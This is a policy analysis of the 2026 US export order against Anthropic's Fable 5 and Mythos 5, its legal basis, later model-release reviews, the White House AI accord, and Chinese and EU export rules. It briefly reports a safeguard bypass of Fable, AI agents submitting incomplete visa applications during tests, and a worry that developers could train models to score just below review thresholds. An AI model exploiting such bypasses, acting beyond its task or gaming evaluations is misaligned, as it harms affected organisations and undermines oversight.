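The government presented the order as a last resort. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. He accused it of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

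The two accounts of whether Anthropic was warned could both be accurate. Anthropic's side says that before Friday no official had told the company that Fable was a threat to national security. The government's side says that Anthropic had a chance to act before the letter. If officials gave the company 90 minutes and Amodei spent them arguing that the bypass was minor, he could have thought he was correcting a mistake while they thought he was refusing to act. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports several calls in which he made that argument.

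Sacks and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of how serious the bypass was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor software flaws, all already known. A US official said the government had run its own tests, but Axios does not report which agency ran them, whether they came before the letter, or what they found.

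China's role is also unclear. Semafor reported that officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. But a source close to Anthropic said that the government had asked Anthropic weeks earlier to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic had quickly done so. Both statements can be true only if the request did not mention China or came from another part of the government.

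Lutnick's reported remark about his goal matters because export law limits what Commerce can order. The department can require a licence to send an item abroad or release it to a foreigner, but export law gives it no general power to stop an American company from selling to Americans. If Lutnick wanted the models offline for everyone, he was using the company's inability to separate foreign customers from American ones to get a result he could not have ordered directly.

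### Amazon and the officials

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. It was also one of the first companies to receive Mythos under Project Glasswing, and it sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's. As an investor, Amazon had much to lose from the shutdown, because Anthropic had just filed to go public and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. But Amazon might also gain from a competitor's shutdown. And as one of the world's largest cloud providers, it had an ordinary reason to fear a better hacking tool.

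The known facts do not show which of these interests moved Jassy. He raised the matter on a call about something else and said other companies' models worried him too, which suggests he was not trying to single out Anthropic. But he must have known how badly Anthropic got on with the administration. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. It then stepped back from the negotiations. Semafor writes, without naming them, that other companies had also given warnings.

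Bessent received the warning, and his call with Jassy started the government's response. The Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, later joined the technical talks. Lutnick signed both letters, and his department's CAISI held technical meetings with the company. The order also improved Lutnick's position, which had been weak. A senior official said of him to Axios, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem."

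Cairncross also held technical meetings, and his quarrel with Bessent over who should lead on AI grew worse. White House staff had sent Jassy to Bessent, and the White House science office took part in the talks. One source told Axios that far more agencies had become involved than a single technical problem would normally require. They became involved mainly after the letter went out.

Many people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic over its Pentagon contract, in which the company had wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A divided appeals panel later let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider.

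Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to applying export controls selectively to a company the administration dislikes. Still, distrust of the company is a likelier cause than revenge, because Bessent had earlier helped reopen contact with Anthropic and the NSA's complaint about the customer list had nothing to do with the Pentagon contract. The Pentagon dispute had surely added to the distrust.

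### Whether other models had the same weakness

More than 80 security executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. They argued that other leading models shared the weakness Amazon had found in Anthropic's. Anthropic had already said that publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without any bypass, and that defenders used this ability every day. If so, switching off Fable did very little to hinder attackers. Researchers had earlier made this marginal-risk argument about open models, whereas Fable was a hosted model.

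The best reply is that a shared weakness can matter more in a stronger model. An attacker who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards would get something close to Mythos, which is stronger than what an attacker gets by bypassing GPT-5.5's. Anthropic itself had said that models of that class were too dangerous for the general public. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had made the legal case against itself by describing its product as a munition.

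Anthropic replied that none of the bypasses it had seen used Mythos capabilities that other models lacked. Outsiders could check this claim if either side published the test results. According to an official on one side of the dispute, the NSA and CAISI rejected Anthropic's first fixes, which is some evidence that government specialists thought the problem was real. The experts' objection is stronger against the decision to single out one company, because Jassy had warned Bessent about every frontier model but Commerce wrote only to Anthropic.

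Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, pointed out another inconsistency. The same government wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China while keeping people in Britain from using the best American models.

### Whether using a model is an export

When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the June order applies only if Fable is an item covered by the Export Administration Regulations and answering the question counts as exporting Fable. The letter relied on two provisions, and neither fits this case well.

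Section 4817 of ECRA, which covers emerging technologies, allows Commerce to impose interim controls, and its text lists telling a single company that it needs a licence as one way to do so. But officials are supposed to identify the technology first, working with other departments and after giving public notice. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had done this and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

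Section 744.22 of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some basis for this fear, but it finds no precedent for applying the provision to all foreign persons regardless of country. Commerce could answer that a narrower order would have been useless because a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need this kind of preventive justification, which would depend on whether Fable's safeguards worked.

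Commerce must also show that a model is "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify that item. The definition lists "models" as an example, but that wording dates back to at least 1996 and was not about AI. The weights fit the definition best, and Anthropic's foreign engineers may work with them directly. But a control on the weights would not cover the programmer in Toronto, who never receives them.

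A different theory is that some of the model's answers are technology. If Fable wrote working attack code for someone abroad, Anthropic would have sent that person code that might help build a controlled hacking tool. But the letter named the two models, not particular answers, and a control on dangerous answers would not cover a French lawyer who asked Fable to shorten a contract. The Cato Institute quotes two lawyers, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who argue that lawmakers designed export rules for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, while a model produces unlimited new answers for users who may be anonymous.

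BIS's guidance is the largest obstacle to treating access as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and Mondaq reports that the opinions were still on the BIS website after the June order. An agency can change its guidance, but Lutnick gave no reason in his letter for doing so.

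The opinions do not answer the argument that access to a model is a slow form of release because users can distill it. Harvard Law Review draws a close parallel with object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, but the deemed export rule excludes object code. If the regulations tolerate that risk, Commerce needs a reason to treat distillation differently. One possible reason is scale, since a rival can collect millions of answers automatically.

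Other laws do cover online services. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, for example, apply to some cloud services under an emergency-powers statute that governs transactions more broadly. That statute also bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Commerce cannot use the statute's broader power without also accepting that limit.

The Remote Access Security Act would close much of the gap by amending ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items covered by the regulations. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Mondaq treats the bill as evidence that Congress thinks BIS lacks the power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims. BIS supports the bill, which makes its claim to already have the power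 more awkward. If the bill became law, Commerce would still have to show that a model is a covered item. When BIS issued its rule on rented chips that November, it tied the licence requirement to the hardware, which the regulations already covered.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face and much better than the one behind the Pentagon's blacklisting. But he also doubted that remote use of a model is an export, so his view is closer to Bullock's than it first appears.

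### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose company, which makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, part of Legion's programming team worked from Canada, and the company had been using Fable 5 to build its product.

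According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the emergency-powers statute, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable. It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. The claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers mattered most, because ECRA exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the law that people normally use to challenge a federal agency.

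Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a halt in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could not win back ground lost while its competitors kept working. This was doubtful, since no competitor had Fable either, although some may have depended on it less. The government could have replied that Anthropic, not Commerce, had cut off Legion's American staff, but that reply would not have applied to the programmers in Canada, whom the letter covered directly.

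Legion's founder, Arthur Rothrock, told Business Standard (*AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*) that he had sued because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the case days after Commerce lifted the order. As in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, the government backed down before a final decision. No judge ruled on whether Commerce may treat access to a model as an export, so officials can make the same argument again.

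### The order beside an ordinary licence decision

| | Ordinary dual-use application | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The exporter can read the control list and apply before shipping | Phone calls on the day, with 90 minutes to act by Anthropic's side's account |
| Evidence | A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law behind them | The letter cited the law but gave no facts, and Anthropic heard the evidence verbally |
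| Deadline | 90 days, with pauses | None for lifting the requirement |
| Other departments | State, Defense and Energy may review the case and escalate it | No interagency review, according to the head of BIS |
| Appeal | Departments can appeal, and the company may present its case to a committee | No set procedure, so Anthropic phoned officials and sent engineers |
| Publication | The rules are public, but individual licences are not | Secret until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June |

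The comparison is slightly unfair, because BIS designed is-informed letters to avoid the slower procedure. HSF Kramer notes that BIS sent Nvidia such letters in 2025 about chip sales to China, and Just Security says the letters usually name particular customers. The Anthropic letter covered everyone in the world who was not an American citizen, a permanent resident or a member of another protected group.

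Officials could also argue that they had to act quickly. If the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks said, attackers could have used it throughout a 90-day review, and the government could restore a hosted model later with little technical difficulty. That justifies acting before a review, but it does not explain why Commerce failed to give written reasons in the following days or had no published test for lifting the order. The House members asked who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria.

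Relief also came outside the licensing procedure. Lutnick's letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for the organisations on his list, rather than granting Anthropic a licence. State, Defense and Energy have a formal right to review any licence application, but not a list that the Secretary attaches to a letter. The NSA gave its views because it took part in the technical talks.

Commerce had a more orderly option. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models of concern in 0Y521, a temporary category of its control list, once it had identified the technical features that concerned it. Other developers could then check whether the entry covered their own models. Amodei had proposed something similar in an essay on AI policy days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model on the basis of an outside assessment, with protection against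 favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

After the order, a developer that passed voluntary review could also no longer assume that the government would take no further action. Anthropic had shown officials its model before release and let them test the safeguards, much as Executive Order 14409 asked, but it lost the right to sell the model three days after launch. R Street Institute calls the letter the compulsory approval that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary scheme. A developer could still benefit from early review, because officials might find a problem before customers came to depend on the model.

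## Model releases and foreign access since July 2026

Two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, officials got OpenAI to limit a model's release, this time without an order. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It showed the government the model beforehand and, at the government's request, launched it that day for only a small group of partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" but thought cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release.

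### GPT-5.6 and the two Anthropic models

By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The wait of about 12 days was shorter than the 30-day review in Executive Order 14409, but the order provides for that review before a developer's partners get the model. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6, and officials were delaying its public release, which the order does not mention.

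Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their names with the government. PYMNTS wrote that the administration had approved them, and National Law Review mentioned reports that OpenAI gave the government approval rights over certain customers. OpenAI's statement is compatible with both accounts, since a company can share a list to give officials a chance to object. If officials did have a veto, they had more power than in the spring, when Anthropic added Mythos customers despite their objections.

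| Model | Limited access | General access | What the government did | What the company chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None | 9 to 12 June, and again from 1 July | Required a licence for foreign users, then dropped the requirement | Anthropic switched it off for everyone and added safeguards |
| Mythos 5 | 9 to 12 June, and again from 26 June | None by late July | Required a licence, exempted listed US institutions, then dropped the requirement | Anthropic had offered it only to selected organisations from the start |
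| GPT-5.6 | From 26 June | Approved by 8 July | Asked for a limited launch | OpenAI had planned an open launch but agreed to wait |

Mythos 5 is the hardest case to explain. Commerce lifted the licence requirement on 30 June, but in late July only approved American institutions could use the model. Anthropic had its own reasons for keeping Mythos from the public, but they did not require it to exclude foreign organisations, and in early June it had admitted organisations from more than 15 countries to its Mythos programme. An informal understanding with officials seems the most likely explanation, though Anthropic may instead have become cautious after losing both models for weeks.

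Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, as Mondaq (2026) reports. In June it had switched off its models for Americans too, because it could not tell them apart from foreigners. If it can tell them apart next time, Commerce will be able to cut off only foreign users. Such an order would anger far fewer American customers, so officials might find it easier to issue.

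### A framework that the public cannot read

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to finish the voluntary review framework, and CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that they had done so. On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

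The only public terms are therefore those in the executive order, which leaves designation to the NSA director and limits early access to 30 days. Nobody outside the process can check how long reviews take or which companies have joined.

Some large developers have read the framework. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published. A company that knows the terms can schedule its launch around a review, while a small developer may not find out that its model qualifies until it asks.

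Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, because developers who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, but that does not justify hiding the deadlines or the names of the agencies that decide. The White House published the rules of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2017 while keeping the software flaws themselves secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests similarly keeping AI tests classified but publishing a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Officials would have to update the screen often to avoid the problems of BIS's fixed threshold for model weights.

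### How allies and infrastructure operators get restricted models

Before June, a foreign organisation that wanted Mythos needed Anthropic's agreement, and American officials might object. Lutnick's letter of 26 June tied access to a list of American institutions. In early July, Axios wrote that it was still uncertain when and how allied countries would get Anthropic's models.

Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. If it does, Britain has the most to lose, because its AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview and published some of the best evidence about that model. If the framework reserves the first 30 days for American agencies, British testers will start later and may finish after a model's release.

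On 8 July OpenAI listed cyber-defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A partnership with NATO followed in November. These agreements give allies access through the company, but they would not protect an ally from a licence requirement like the one Commerce imposed on Anthropic.

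Britain also agreed a partnership with the US government on AI and autonomy, which its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 22 September. It covers military interoperability and the protection of critical infrastructure. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that people in Westminster worry about an American "kill switch" and that some policymakers think the country is becoming too dependent on an ally it cannot trust. A British agency that used a hosted American model could lose access to it within hours, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

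American operators have easier routes. A large bank can join a developer's partner programme, as JPMorganChase did with Project Glasswing. Under the executive order, smaller operators can ask CISA for help.

The order does not specify which agency represents the government in choosing partners, and the Anthropic case did not settle this. A US official quoted by Axios said that several agency heads approved Anthropic's changes one after another. A foreign bank would have trouble knowing which of these officials to approach.

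### Macron's warning and other suppliers

Emmanuel Macron gave his warning about an American off switch in June, while Fable and Mythos were offline, at a G7 lunch with President Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. He said cutting off access would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that had built on their models. Allies at the summit also called for global cooperation on safety standards, Axios reports. Common standards might help allies understand why the United States had withdrawn a model, but would not stop it from doing so.

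Chinese companies offered an alternative within weeks. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July. A company that runs a model from published weights on its own computers cannot lose access to it because of a letter from the US government. RANE warns that American restrictions could help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

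There is less evidence that allied governments have switched to Chinese models. National Law Review reports that Chinese models account for about 61 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often choose on price, so their choices don't reliably predict what a ministry or bank will do. Singapore's national model, SEA-LION, and the UAE's K2 Think are both built on Alibaba's Qwen, but their developers chose it in 2025, before the order against Anthropic.

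Allies that want to depend on neither the United States nor China have few options. Those two countries control roughly 90 percent of the computing power used to develop frontier AI. France's Mistral comes closest to offering a third choice, but National Law Review describes its best model as a strong open-weight model, not a frontier one. South Korea reportedly removed the internet company Naver from its national model programme because it had relied on components trained elsewhere. The June order gave allies a reason to look for other suppliers, but most would have to accept a weaker model or a Chinese one.

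### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

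Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that measured different things.

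The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Official documents now use SI for AI in general, including systems that are not smarter than people. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will hire their outside auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance. The dates make it easier to notice if a company breaks its promise. The accord's controls cover how a company supervises its models but don't specify which customers or countries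 may use them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is a vice chair. The other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose in 2025 to chair the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who took over the federal personnel office that year. None of the four comes from the Commerce or Treasury departments, which led the response to Amazon's warning in June.

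The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations. MeriTalk (2026) counts from Trump's announcement, which would make the deadline 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from 15 October, when the members adopted a charter, which would make the deadline 12 February.

At that first meeting, the members decided to ask the president's science advisers to study the dangers of AI. The study's three subjects are cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and what the members called "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, the members did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord, and Michael will build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents.

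The Force's first case concerned an incident rather than a release. Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory incident reports. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents, including notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

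Clayton may also let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He would know the idea from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers and can enforce them by fining or expelling members. An AI body without similar powers would add little to the accord.

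### Bills and rules about models

In November, BIS took model weights off its control list, which was the main federal rule change on models since October. Individual export licences are confidential, so a licence for a model could exist without the public knowing.

Congress has been more active. By early December, members had put forward three bills that would create a regulator for advanced AI inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

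| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary could block release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

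Any of these bills would let the government stop a company from releasing a model to Americans, which export law does not clearly allow. The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, during which developers could release several generations of models.

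Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully impose a general licensing system without a statute authorizing it. The Commerce Department did cite a statute against Anthropic, but no court has ruled on whether it applies. A new law would settle that question and could give companies a right to go to court, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has proposed.

### Whether a procedure has replaced bargaining

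The Center for American Progress calls the current arrangement a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". It argues that OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 because of what had happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, though OpenAI also had its own reasons to want good relations with the government. Hashim, who favours stronger regulation, similarly writes that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

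GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 followed a similar path. Each developer showed officials its model, a limited group used it, and the government had a say in whether more people could. But officials imposed a legal requirement on Anthropic and only made a request to OpenAI. A source told Axios that OpenAI could not follow Anthropic's negotiations, so it could not use them as a guide. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the system "almost vibes-based" in June because officials had not hired the experts or done the preparation it needed.

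The secret framework may have made the process more predictable since then, at least for the large companies that have read it. In November, Zvi's *AI #195* noted new models from all three leading American developers, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Releases at that pace could mean either that the review works quickly or that developers skip it.

The accord's audit dates are the clearest sign of a settled routine, but they do not apply to releases. A company applying for an ordinary dual-use licence knows which departments may review its application and how long they have. An AI developer can learn from the published terms only the 30-day limit on early access and which agencies designed the review. If officials ask the developer to delay a launch, as they asked OpenAI, the terms set no deadline for the officials' answer and provide no appeal.

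## How China, the European Union and the United Kingdom decide

China proposed adding model weights to its control list a month before BIS removed them from the US list. Neither the European Union nor Britain lists the weights of general-purpose models. Even so, all three have laws that could stop some transfers or releases.

### China's catalogue, TikTok and Manus

China's Foreign Trade Law lets the Commerce Ministry keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The ministry writes the catalogue with the Ministry of Science and Technology. To export a technology that needs a licence, a company must get a letter of intent from commerce officials before it starts substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer, then get the licence after it signs the contract. Officials have 30 working days to decide on the letter and 15 to decide on the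 licence.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the catalogue as a list of technologies, such as rare-earth processing, in which Chinese dominance gives Beijing leverage. In July 2025 the ministries added several ways of making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China is confident of its lead.

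The catalogue first affected a well-known AI product in August 2020. After President Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business, Beijing expanded the catalogue to cover technology that recommends content by analysing users' data. ByteDance then needed an export licence to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm. That sale never took place. When a joint venture with American investors took over the American business in January 2026, ByteDance licensed the algorithm to it and kept ownership.

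The Commerce Ministry has also examined AI companies that leave China. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. The Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, then led a security review that forced the companies to reverse it. The officials had to rely on their power over investment, but under the new proposal, according to ChinaTalk, such a deal would need an export licence even if the company had first moved its headquarters abroad.

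### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). One prohibited entry covers AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government systems.

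The entry on large models covers weights, source code, architecture and training methods. It applies to any model that used at least 10^26 operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights), or ranks in the world's top ten.

The first threshold is the one BIS chose for 4E091. When BIS announced that rule in January 2025, the Chinese ministry called it a misuse of export controls, according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). The ministry now says its own draft follows common international practice. At first, the computing test would not have covered any Chinese training run. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

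Four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. A parameter count suits Chinese developers, who are short of computing power and often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each answer. But developers choose how large to make a model. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a 750-billion-parameter model, and said it matched models three or four times as large.

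The top-ten test is the least predictable. Performance, safety, training efficiency and volume of use can all count, and the draft does not name a body to do the ranking. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the ranking applies at the time of export, so a model could need a licence in March but not in June if competitors had overtaken it.

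Chinese officials also answered the question American lawyers were still arguing about after the June order against Anthropic. Under the commerce ministry's answers to journalists, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China.

| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They use it over the internet | Outside the controls |
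| They run a lightweight version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls |
| The developer runs it in its own cloud abroad | An export, but the developer may get an automatic licence |
| A foreign customer receives the weights to run itself | An export that needs a licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence for the release; no control once the technology is public |

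A Chinese company could therefore serve a bank in Brazil from Beijing without seeking approval, while Commerce required a licence for Anthropic to do much the same from the United States. The ministry said it had consulted the main companies beforehand, and the exemptions protect the usual ways those companies earn money abroad. They still could not freely sell the technology itself or the company that owns it.

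The draft sets separate tests for training data. It would prohibit exporting a model that was trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category, and is offered as a service. Exporting one trained on "important data", the next category, would require a licence, unless that data was public or made up no more than 0.1 percent of the total and the developer met several safety conditions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this can apply even if the data never leaves China.

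The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the transfer had already begun. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks officials want better information before they decide what to license.

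### Why Beijing has tolerated open weights

Open release helped Chinese companies catch up commercially. They were behind the American leaders and gave up revenue in exchange for users, trust and name recognition. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by mid-2026 and were the basis of about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to National Law Review. The Chinese government wants foreign developers to depend on Chinese technology, so it had little reason to stop these releases.

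The draft mostly continues that policy. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and went ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying companies could continue "their commercialization efforts as usual". State media had an obvious reason to calm the industry, but the two releases did take place. The exemption for published technology also gives developers a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final.

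Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not use one to publish a model that fell under the ban on malicious code. Companies seem to have responded to this limit. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models in November, and that Alibaba launched its newest Qwen without publishing the weights.

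Alibaba's decision could be the start of a wider change, but it also has a commercial explanation, because a company with a large cloud business earns more when customers cannot run its best model themselves. Whatever Alibaba's motive, the security concern is real. In October the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is leaving the flow of open models alone while making clear that it could stop them. I agree, except that Beijing could stop only future models.

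### The European Union's two separate powers

The European Union's dual-use regulation, 2021/821, requires a licence to export any item on a common list. The Commission updates the list, but member states issue the licences. If Mistral wanted to export a listed item from Paris, it would apply to the French authorities, and the Commission could not overrule them.

No entry on the list covers the weights of a general-purpose model. A model built specifically to run spyware might fall under the controls on intrusion software. A national authority can also require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This power resembles the American is-informed letter, but it would not support an order against every foreigner.

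Article 9 lets member states impose their own controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to require licences to export some of ASML's chipmaking machines, after long pressure from the United States. France could do the same for model weights, although this would restrict the only European company close to the frontier. Such controls would probably not cover published weights, because the common list exempts software and technology in the public domain.

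The Commission has a different power under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

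The Commission's power to withdraw a model covers only the European market. Suppose it withdrew a model because it was too good at breaking into hospital networks. The provider would have to cut off its customers in Poland, but a criminal in Belarus could go on using the model against Polish hospitals. An export control would aim to block the criminal's access while letting the Polish customers keep theirs.

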